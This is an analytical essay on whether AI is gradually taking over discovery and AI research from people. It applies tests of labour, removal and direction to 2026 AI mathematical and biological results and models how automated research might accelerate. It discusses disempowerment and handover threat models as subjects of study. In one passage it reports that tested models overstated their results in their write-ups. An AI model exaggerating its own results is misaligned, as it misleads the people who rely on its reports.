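Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual decline leave out the sort of reaction seen in demands for labels and filters. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the loss of influence worse. They treat people as onlookers, although disruptive technology has repeatedly led to organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, and thinks that trends may branch or reverse.

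Jedlička adds that the greatest upheaval might come before the technology does. The expectation of very powerful AI could set off conflicts between those who depend on the AI industry and those who fear it, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail because customers rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". It is close to the opposite of a handover, because people would drive it.

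Kulveit and colleagues had answered part of this criticism in advance. They accept that people might notice what was happening, but doubt that they could coordinate to stop it. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the profits to influence laws and public opinion, and a state with AI surveillance could break up protests before they grew. If a country held back, the most powerful economies might belong to states whose people had the least influence. These are reasons resistance might fail, but they don't show that it would. The researchers think intervention is still possible and propose taxes on AI revenue and required human oversight, though they expect measures that limit AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. Jedlička's criticism therefore weakens their account more as a forecast than as a warning.

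The history of resistance also gives some support to both sides. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges. Strikes have often worked better, but mainly because employers needed the strikers. The Hollywood writers could stop productions because the studios had no other way to get good scripts. If AI could write them, a strike would have much less force. People are likely to have the most power to resist early on, while others still need their work, but their loss of influence is also hardest to see then.

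### Telling a handover from ordinary delegation

People have long delegated to doctors, pilots and accountants without losing control of their lives. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, holds that deferring to a model is neither a problem in itself nor a sure sign of disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter condition for permanent disempowerment, which dependence alone does not meet: people must have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

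A formal right to take a task back isn't enough, however. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could keep such a right but lose the ability to use it. Institutions come to see human judgement as slow and expensive, so they delegate more. People lose the skills they no longer use, and without those skills they can't challenge the machine's decisions. Suppose a country's hospitals stop training radiologists and let AI read all their scans. In the first year, doctors could take over again within days. After thirty years the hospitals would still have the legal right to switch the system off, but nearly all of the old radiologists would have retired, and training new ones would take a decade or more, with almost nobody left to teach them.

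In a gradual handover, machines would come to have the main role in deciding the direction of technology and culture, and people could no longer take that role back. Hospitals that cannot go back to working without their machines are dependent on them, but people have not handed over medicine as long as they still decide which diseases to study and which treatments are worth their cost.

The measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose mostly don't capture this difference. They include the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture that it creates and the complexity of laws. These show how much people have delegated, but not whether they could reverse it. The researchers list how to tell helpful support from harmful replacement as an open question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) likewise calls for a formal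 framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Regular trials of how well people work without AI would be more informative. A government office could work without its AI system for a week each year and record what went wrong, and a hospital could have doctors read a random sample of scans before seeing the machine's answer. If results got steadily worse from one trial to the next, people would be losing the ability to take over.

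Whether delegation is reversible also depends on who tries to reverse it. If human review would add 10 per cent to a company's costs and its profit margin is 5 per cent, the company can't bring back review alone without making a loss. If a law required all its competitors to do the same, prices would rise and most of the companies would survive. A country competing with other countries may be in the same position as the single company, and then only an agreement among the rivals would help. Governments can usually bind the companies within their borders, but no institution has comparable power over governments. The hardest tasks to take back would therefore be those, such as defence, that states hand to machines to keep up with one another.

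## How much discovery AI already does by itself

In 2026 the most advanced AI models became able to do mathematical research. According to *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026), such a model can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no help from a mathematician. Mathematics is the first place to look to see whether machines are taking over the main role in discovery.

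The tests of labour (who did the work), removal (whether it could go on without people) and direction (who set the goal and selected among the results) also apply to a single discovery. Only the removal test needs adapting, to ask whether the AI would have finished if everyone had walked away once it was running. This is easier to pass than the test for a whole civilisation, because it leaves out the work people had to do to build the computers and start the run.

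### Famous problems in mathematics and computing

People guided the AI most closely in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), apart from some that mathematicians already understood, lie on a single line. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model.

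Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge steered the work towards combining two quite different ideas that were present in a simplified "toy" setting, then found the right full-scale situation to apply them to. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example involves multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for other number systems, and one proof relies on multiplicity, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. The toy setting led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating it with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X links, or a thousand links for a sum up to one million.

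Alpöge's share of the work was small in volume but probably necessary. Kakaes wrote that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Kakaes also contrasted Alpöge's months of work with OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. The timeline in Alpöge's statement begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends 41 days later, so some of what Alpöge knew may have come from another company's AI.

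A weaker result on the same function needed much less guidance. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros lie on Riemann's line, and in August Anthropic announced that Claude had raised that bound to 67.2 per cent. A person who was not a mathematician set the task and mostly sent encouragement, while Claude chose the mathematics. Claude's first 650 ideas failed, and the person prompted it to try again. Without those prompts the run might well have ended in failure, so the result doesn't quite pass the removal test. But sending them took no mathematical ability, and a few lines of code could do the same.

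The clearest case of an AI working alone is Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem asks whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis held that the steps any method needs must grow at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, so no such c exists. The method also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists.

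According to the paper's provenance statement, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input". It wrote 14 million tokens (word fragments), or roughly ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper appeared on Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers that makes contributors disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand. In its entry, Anthropic lists the text as primarily AI-generated and says its contributors understand "some parts" of it.

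An internal OpenAI model produced a similar result at about the same time, which makes it less likely that either discovery depended on one researcher's clever prompt. But "no human input" applies to the search for the algorithm, not the choice of question. Computer scientists had formulated the hypothesis a quarter-century earlier, and it was worth refuting because they had based so many other results on it.

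OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows how people can choose a problem and leave nearly everything else to machines. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 1 September, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on every open Millennium Prize problem, each of which carries a $1 million prize, and on a few other problems. According to the company's timeline, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the model's agents had an answer on Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first of them started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

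If all of the roughly 10,000 agents had run for the whole 88 hours, they would have done about a hundred years of continuous work. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". People decided that the question deserved that much money, and making such decisions is a large part of directing research.

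In late November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song described a smaller role for themselves than any of these researchers had. Their paper gives a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. The method makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network, a combination computer scientists had sought for decades. On his blog, Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. By the labour test, the discovery belongs mostly to the model. But the three researchers also did the selection, deciding whether the ideas were sound and in what form other people should read them.

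### A search through DNA

Biology has fewer cases, and they are harder to judge because a find in a database is only the start of a discovery. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. If all the agents ran throughout, they worked nearly 20,000 hours in total, which would take a person working 40 hours a week almost ten years.

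In early October, nobody knew what the system does. Finding out means growing cells, purifying enzymes and watching what they cut, and for now people do most of that. An AI that proves a theorem has finished its job, but these agents had produced a promising candidate that would have gone untested without people.

### Who found it?

The fluid-flow and biology results both led to disputes over credit, and in each case the people who complained had used the companies' own AI tools.

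Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge on closely related problems for almost a year. They relied heavily on Claude and on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. After being told that OpenAI had heard about their progress, they contacted the company and learned that it had a team working on a related problem with a similar approach. According to Buckmaster, whom Willison quotes, OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt after receiving information about their work. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, but got no answer.

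OpenAI has since denied looking at their data. It said it was unlikely that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Sam Altman wrote that, now that the company can see the other proof, the two approaches appear to be different. OpenAI offered to wait until Buckmaster had published, or to let him write the paper about OpenAI's result, but it would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he works for a competitor.

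The agents may not have received any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's mathematics, but Altman admitted that OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumour that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. A company that knows a problem has been solved has reason to think a search may succeed before it spends millions of dollars on one. People supplied that knowledge, which doesn't appear in the proof.

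Both sides of the dispute also combined people and AI. Buckmaster and Alpöge had relied on AI throughout, including OpenAI's, and on 20 November they announced a stronger solution than the company's. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points out that this would have been huge news if the Riemann proof had not come out on the same day. Even the participants might struggle to say what each person and each machine contributed to either solution.

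Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Claude's discovery in biology was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. Two groups can find the same thing independently, and Guilbeault and colleagues describe research that predicts such coincidences from the state of a field. They are probably more common when both groups search the same public databases.

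The training data and a full record of what people typed would settle these disputes, but the companies whose claims are in question hold most of that evidence. Their statements about how little people did therefore deserve more caution than the results, which anyone with a proof checker or a DNA database can examine.

The names on papers also don't show how much AI did by itself, because companies assign credit differently. OpenAI has listed the company, with no human authors, on the mathematical results it has posted since May. Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, published in June, which holds that credit and responsibility belong to people, not automated systems. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, according to Kakaes, who thinks the true share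 is probably much higher.

David Holmes, who co-wrote the declaration, told Kakaes that an author used to be someone who had the idea, wrote the text, would be embarrassed by a mistake, and could answer questions about the work. AI can now do the first two for many theorems, but it isn't embarrassed by mistakes in a way that would reassure a journal. An earlier OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in the plane. It drew on difficult mathematics by people, but the mathematician Tim Gowers thought that no human should get credit for the solution itself. That seems right, because mathematicians cite the earlier work that made a theorem possible without sharing credit for the theorem with everyone who did that work.

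Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes a way to measure what is left for people to contribute. An evaluator would subtract from a paper everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person had done it by hand, and give credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts and taking responsibility. The rule is useful for hiring because it rewards mathematicians for what only they can provide. It is less useful as a record of who discovered what, because a theorem that someone proved alone in 2024 would count as less of a human achievement as AI models improved, even though that person had done all the work.

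### Why proofs suit AI

These successes cluster in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a computer can check a finished proof. Suppose that a model has one chance in a thousand of solving a problem in a single attempt, and that it makes N independent attempts. The chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − 0.999ᴺ.

If a model gets a proof right once in a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof in 10,000 independent attempts is more than 99.99 per cent, and about ten will be correct. A proof checker accepts those ten and rejects the rest, so even a model that is nearly always wrong becomes a reliable source of theorems. An expert who never rejects a correct answer but is fooled by one wrong answer in a hundred would accept the ten correct answers along with about a hundred wrong ones, so only one accepted answer in eleven would be right. Attempts by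 copies of the same model aren't really independent, so the gain from a checker is smaller than these figures suggest, but the checker still rejects wrong answers that the expert would accept.

Checking also lets thousands of agents build on one another's results without having to trust them, because false steps fail the check before anyone uses them.

It also lets people accept a result before they understand it. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language. He said versions in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take about 17 years to read at 40 pages a day. The outline he posted made no sense to experts. One told Kakaes that it reads "like it was written by an insane person". Yet within a day the Lean community had certified that the code proves the hypothesis.

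Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted the questions that such a check must answer. They were whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes an outside check. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written kernel then checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems and found no errors. Only the first of Buzzard's questions needs human judgement, and the statement it concerns is far shorter than the proof.

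Understanding is coming much more slowly. Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems, but it still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Some mathematicians worry that results like these will weaken human understanding and effort, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). People can still select the correct proofs, since a machine can check them, but they may find it harder to select the interesting ones, because that requires knowing what the proofs contain.

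Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Kai Williams takes that possibility seriously, but also the possibility that the ability to solve the hardest problems in mathematics won't carry over to much outside mathematics and coding. The same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

### Research without a proof checker

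Two experiments on AI research bear on this disagreement. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, published the first, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, in October 2026. Models had to invent a way of training AI as good as a recent human method they had not seen, and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent.

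The task had a definite test, because anyone can train a model with a new method and measure how well it does. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, it should have suited AI. Perhaps the important difference from proving theorems is the price of each attempt. A computer can check a step in a proof in moments and get the same answer every time, while testing a training method takes hours of expensive computing and gives a noisy result. A few thousand dollars buy very few attempts, so the researcher has to guess well about which ones to make. The models showed little of this skill, which good researchers call taste.

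They also overstated their results in their write-ups. An exaggerated claim fails to compile in Lean, but in most other research a person who knows the field has to notice it.

The models that Epoch AI tested were not the strongest of the autumn. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. But the human method was already in their training data, so their scores don't show how much they would have invented without it. This problem will recur, because each such test needs a good human idea that is not yet in the training data.

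In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research with no fixed measure of success in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the agents two questions that people had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on each question rejected the agents' results. Two questions are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard on work that competes with their own.

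### How much of AI research AI does

Anthropic reportedly says that Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its shared codebase, and that Claude leads about 26 per cent of the work of developing the company's models, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026.

The figure for code measures only labour, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents would have scored 100 per cent on it.

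The figure of 26 per cent could mean much more, depending on what counts as leading. If Claude leads a piece of work whenever it carries out a researcher's whole assignment, the figure also measures labour, though in larger units. If Claude decides which experiments to run and when to abandon a line of work, it already has some control over the direction of AI research at one of the leading companies, and it would have more if it also chose which abilities the next model should have. Even on the narrowest reading, the share has grown at least 26-fold since February. That growth can't continue for long, because even another fourfold increase would take the share past 100 per cent, but it means any judgement about the present will quickly go out of date.

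This figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's test, in which Claude Fable 5 did badly at research. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic uses newer models internally than the one Epoch AI tested. The rest may be the kind of work involved. Developing a model takes a lot of cleaning data, fixing crashes and rerunning experiments with small changes, where it is fairly clear what a good result looks like. An AI could lead a quarter of model development by doing such work, without inventing a training method.

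### The cases against the three tests

The table applies the removal test to each project by itself, from the moment people started the AI.

| Case | Share of the work | Continuing without people | Choice of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Shared ideas at first, mostly AI near the end | No, the guide seems to have been necessary | People |
| Zeros on Riemann's line | AI | Not quite, a person kept prompting it to continue | A person set the task and AI chose the methods |
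| Exponential Time Hypothesis | AI, with people helping on the presentation | Yes, for the core algorithm | People posed the question decades ago |
| Navier–Stokes | AI | Apparently yes | People, after hearing a rumour |
| Minimum spanning trees | AI had the main ideas, and people checked and simplified them | Unclear | A long-standing human problem |
| CRISPR-like system | AI did the search, but how much people guided it is in dispute | No, laboratory work remains | In dispute |
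| Epoch AI's test | AI | It finished, but with a small part of the human gain | People |
| Kirgis and colleagues' test | AI did all the engineering | It finished, but the original authors rejected the results | People |
| Anthropic's model development | AI writes most of the code and leads about a quarter of the work | No | Mostly people, depending on what "leads" means |

AI meets the choice-of-goals test least often, and it doesn't clearly meet it in any of these cases. It does well on the share-of-work test, even in the two experiments that failed. It passes the removal test in one case and apparently in another, but only in the weak form, because no group of AI systems has gone from one discovery to the next without someone paying for the computers.

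But the list of cases is biased on this point. The Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem made headlines because people had agreed for generations that they mattered, and companies that want to show off a model will pick such problems. If an AI posed and answered a question of its own, few people would notice, and fewer would know whether it mattered. OpenAI released hundreds of results in October (377 by Kakaes's count and 706 significant ones by Kai Williams's), and most of them never became famous. Finding the first signs of machines choosing goals in mathematics would require knowing who picked those questions, and whether later work by people or machines takes up any question that an AI was the first to ask.

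## Whether automated research speeds itself up

AI already helps to build better AI, and at Anthropic it reportedly leads about a quarter of the work. How fast a handover would come depends on how strong this feedback is. If each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner, Good's chain of machines designing machines could be mostly complete within a few years. If each improvement takes longer than the last, AI would still get better, but people would have decades to adapt their laws, build the global institutions that Last finds missing, or notice that they were losing influence. Narayanan's view of AI as a normal technology also depends on the feedback staying weak.

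The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that debates about AI safety should centre on this question. Introducing a guest essay by the science-fiction author Ramez Naam (2026), *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he wrote that the AI of 2040 "is going to look godlike" with or without an explosion. He may be right about what AI will be able to do, but the speed of the change would still matter, because a parliament that needs five years to pass a law and see how it works can respond to a change that takes thirty years but can do very little about one that takes two.

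### A model of the feedback

Economists who study growth use a short equation for how research effort turns into progress. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much work a fixed set of computers can do with it, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

(dA/dt)/A = c·R^λ·A^(−β).

The left side is the growth rate of A, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly research effort affects the growth rate. With λ = 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41 per cent, because researchers duplicate one another's work and queue for the same computers. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.3 and constant effort, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 19 per cent.

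While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed set of computers. Software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort, so R rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

(dA/dt)/A = k·A^(λ−β), where k is another constant.

There are three cases:

- If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates.
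- If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant, and progress is a steady exponential.
- If λ is less than β, the growth rate falls, and progress slows without ever stopping.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β) and divides the time to the next doubling by the same factor. If the first doubling takes 12 months and λ − β = 0.2, each later doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 93 months in total. If λ − β = −0.2, each takes 1.15 times as long as the one before, and the total time grows without limit.

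| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Sixth doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Time to improve 32-fold | 46 months | 60 months | 81 months |
| Time to improve about 1,000-fold | 70 months | 120 months | 242 months |

The columns end up far apart, but two years in, the doubling times of an accelerating and a slowing series differ by only a few months, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide.

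Physical limits would stop the accelerating series before it reached infinity. Its fiftieth doubling would take less than ten hours and its hundredth about 35 seconds, while training one large model takes weeks. Any given task also has a most efficient possible program, and signals inside a computer cannot travel faster than light. But Marcus Hutter, who studies the theory of general intelligence, argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that today's computers are so far from these limits that reaching them would still transform the world. The limits may still allow a thousandfold improvement in six years.

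Progress can speed up even as each research step gets harder. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, keeping up a constant pace takes 52 per cent more effort after every doubling. AI that does its own research supplies 100 per cent more, so the pace increases.

### Bottlenecks

The model treats research as one kind of work that AI either does or doesn't do. Real projects combine many kinds, and some may be impossible to speed up. If a project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days of the work instantly but can't speed up the other 10, the project now takes 10 days, and no further improvement in AI can shorten it. Most of that gain comes early. If AI does the 90 days of work only ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, which is already 5.3 times as fast as before, and unlimited further progress would not quite double that speed.

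Computing power is the most obvious candidate for the remaining tenth. An AI can rewrite a program overnight, but new chips need factories, which take years to build. Hutter thought that an intelligence explosion on fixed computing power was implausible, even with better algorithms. But Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that computing power now triples each year. That growth depends on investment, power stations and construction, which better software does not speed up by much.

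Experiments are harder to separate from computing power, because testing a new training method means training a model with it. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that preparing an experiment in hours instead of days does not shorten the wait for a training run. Faster coding then just lengthens the queue for the computers. AI could shorten the queue by choosing better experiments, but that takes research taste, which the models in Epoch AI's test mostly lacked.

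Human review may also stay slow. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. As long as AI produces many proposals but cannot tell which are worth pursuing, people will have to sort them at human reading speed.

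Unlike a shortage of chips, human review is a bottleneck that a company can remove at any time, by accepting what the AI proposes. Review also keeps people in the main role, as clinical trials do, so a company that dropped it to speed up its research would be carrying out part of the handover from people to AI.

The ten-day project has a strict bottleneck because nothing can substitute for the slow part. Laboratories can usually substitute to some extent, for example by thinking harder before using scarce computers or by testing an idea on a small model before a large one. Kwa's figures suggest that coding and the rest of research are not needed in fixed proportion either. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If code were useful only in fixed proportion to their other work, even instant coding would at most free that half for the other work, so both kinds of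 output could at most double. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

An eightfold rise is far above that limit, but only if the extra code is useful. Kwa warns that AI may write longer code for the same job, and that people may produce barely useful programs because it has become easy and fun. His result also concerns only how researchers divide their time, so it doesn't settle whether a shortage of computing power would be a strict bottleneck.

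### Objections to a runaway process

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected AI to surpass human intelligence but thought a runaway process unlikely. One of his six arguments is that a machine can improve itself forever and still gain little. If each generation improves by half as much as the last, its intelligence never more than doubles. The arithmetic is right, but diminishing returns need not lead to a ceiling, as they do in this example. In the slowing case in the table, software takes about twenty years to improve a thousandfold and then keeps improving. Walsh would need evidence that returns shrink as fast as in his example. Early AI systems that improved quickly and then stalled are weak evidence about systems that take part in research.

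Walsh put more weight on the difference between being good at a task and being good at improving at it. He noted that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but that better speech recognition hadn't improved deep learning, and that people had made every improvement to the learning algorithms. That was true in 2016, but today's models help to develop their successors. The gap between the two abilities has therefore narrowed, though Epoch AI's test suggests that it hasn't closed.

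He also objected that human intelligence is one point on a long scale, with no reason to be a tipping point. That is a fair point about intelligence, but the feedback could strengthen for an economic reason. Once AI can replace the people who do AI research, the number of trained people no longer limits research effort. AI need not reach the human level in abilities that this research doesn't require.

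Walsh also argues from the theory of computation. If solving a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer twice as fast can handle only size n + 1 in the same time, so exponential growth in computer speed brings only linear growth in the size of problem it can solve. Progress can also come from better methods, as it did when an AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Some problems will resist every method, and no computer can solve the undecidable ones. But research seldom requires exact answers to the hardest cases. Walsh accepts that much of AI relies on rules of thumb, though he adds that their quality has limits too.

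Hutter agrees with most of Chalmers's analysis but questions what would explode. A program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly cannot play better on a faster computer. Hutter's general measure of intelligence is the average performance an agent can expect over every possible environment, with simpler environments counting for more. This measure runs from zero to one, so it also has a maximum, which he thinks may rule out an explosion. He also doubts that people are anywhere near the maximum, and suggests that close to it a tiny advantage might decide which agents survive.

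Hutter argues that greater speed does not amount to greater intelligence. If a virtual society and everything around it ran a thousand times faster, its members would notice no change and would be no cleverer. This distinction matters for defining intelligence but much less for who does the inventing, because such a society would complete a century of work in about five weeks of outside time, provided it could do its experiments inside the simulation.

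In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on poorly supported growth assumptions. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, one of the ideas he disputes is Bostrom's account of recalcitrance, or how hard a system is to improve. Bostrom supposes that intelligence has doubled about every 18 months, which implies that recalcitrance falls as the system becomes more powerful. In the model above, that would make λ − β equal to 1, so each doubling would take half as long as the one before and the entire series would be over in three years. Thorstad replies that hardware has improved exponentially for fifty years while intelligence has grown much more slowly, so recalcitrance has probably been rising.

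This is a strong objection to Bostrom's value of 1, but acceleration only requires a value above zero, which is compatible with rising difficulty. The hardware record is also hard to use because intelligence has no natural unit. Walsh notes that exponential growth becomes a straight line if one measures its logarithm. Hutter shows the reverse with a chess program whose skill rises steadily towards a maximum of 1. Reporting 1/(1 − skill) instead of skill gives a figure that grows to infinity, although the program plays the same chess. Thorstad is right that defenders of an explosion have to supply evidence for their growth assumptions, and the relevant evidence is about how much progress research effort produces.

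### How large the returns are

No one has measured λ and β precisely for AI research, but rough values are available. Kwa takes one from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who suggests that the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. On this assumption, ten times as much labour on the same computers would make research 3.5 times as fast. Kwa estimated in July that AI coding tools had multiplied the effective output of Anthropic's researchers by about 2.8, before any discount for low-value code. That would make research 1.77 times as fast. To double the speed, each researcher's output would have to rise 3.5-fold.

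If AI replaces labour while the number of computers stays fixed, λ is then about 0.55. The past pace of progress gives a way to estimate β. If progress was steady while companies kept adding people and computers, the extra input must have just cancelled the rising difficulty. For example, suppose that computing power tripled each year and the number of researchers doubled. Research input then rose by a factor of 3^0.45 × 2^0.55, or 2.4 a year. What this implies depends on how fast the software was improving:

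- If it improved threefold a year, β = ln 2.4/ln 3 = 0.80. That is above 0.55, so progress on fixed computers would slow down.
- If it improved tenfold a year, β = ln 2.4/ln 10 = 0.38, and progress would accelerate.

Whether automated research would speed itself up depends on whether AI software used to improve by more or less than about fivefold a year. The inputs behind this threshold are round numbers chosen to show the method, but the answer really is sensitive to the past rate of improvement. Anyone who is unsure whether that rate was threefold or tenfold a year must also be unsure of the answer.

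Naam firmly expects the feedback loop to slow down. He argues that, on the best current data, it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve extremely quickly compared with other technologies, but with sharply diminishing returns, and to need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

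A loop that can't sustain itself still adds speed. Let s be the strength of the loop as a fraction of what it needs to sustain itself, which in the model is λ/β. While growing numbers of chips and staff push software forward at a steady rate, each gain produces a further gain s times as large, which produces another s² times as large, and so on. The total multiplies the pace by

1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s).

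If Naam's measure of strength matches this one, s is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI would eventually make progress only 11 to 25 per cent faster. At s = 0.5, the pace would double and then stay there. The sum has no limit only if s reaches 1. One weakness in Naam's estimate is that it relies on data from a period when people still did most of the research, and s should rise as AI takes over more of it.

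In November, Naam (2026) added company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compared forecasts of how long a task AI can complete with 80 per cent success to figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 33 times those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times those Google found. This is good evidence against using benchmarks to predict when AI will do a year's research alone. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback, because AI that manages only short tasks can still speed up research that contains many such tasks.

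### The measured speed-up at Anthropic

In September Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with access to Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, data on training and staffing, and about fifteen employees.

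The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

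That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also varied the analysis, for instance by changing its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. This is the problem of units again, since how much faster the scores rise depends on how far apart the index places easy and hard tasks. The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

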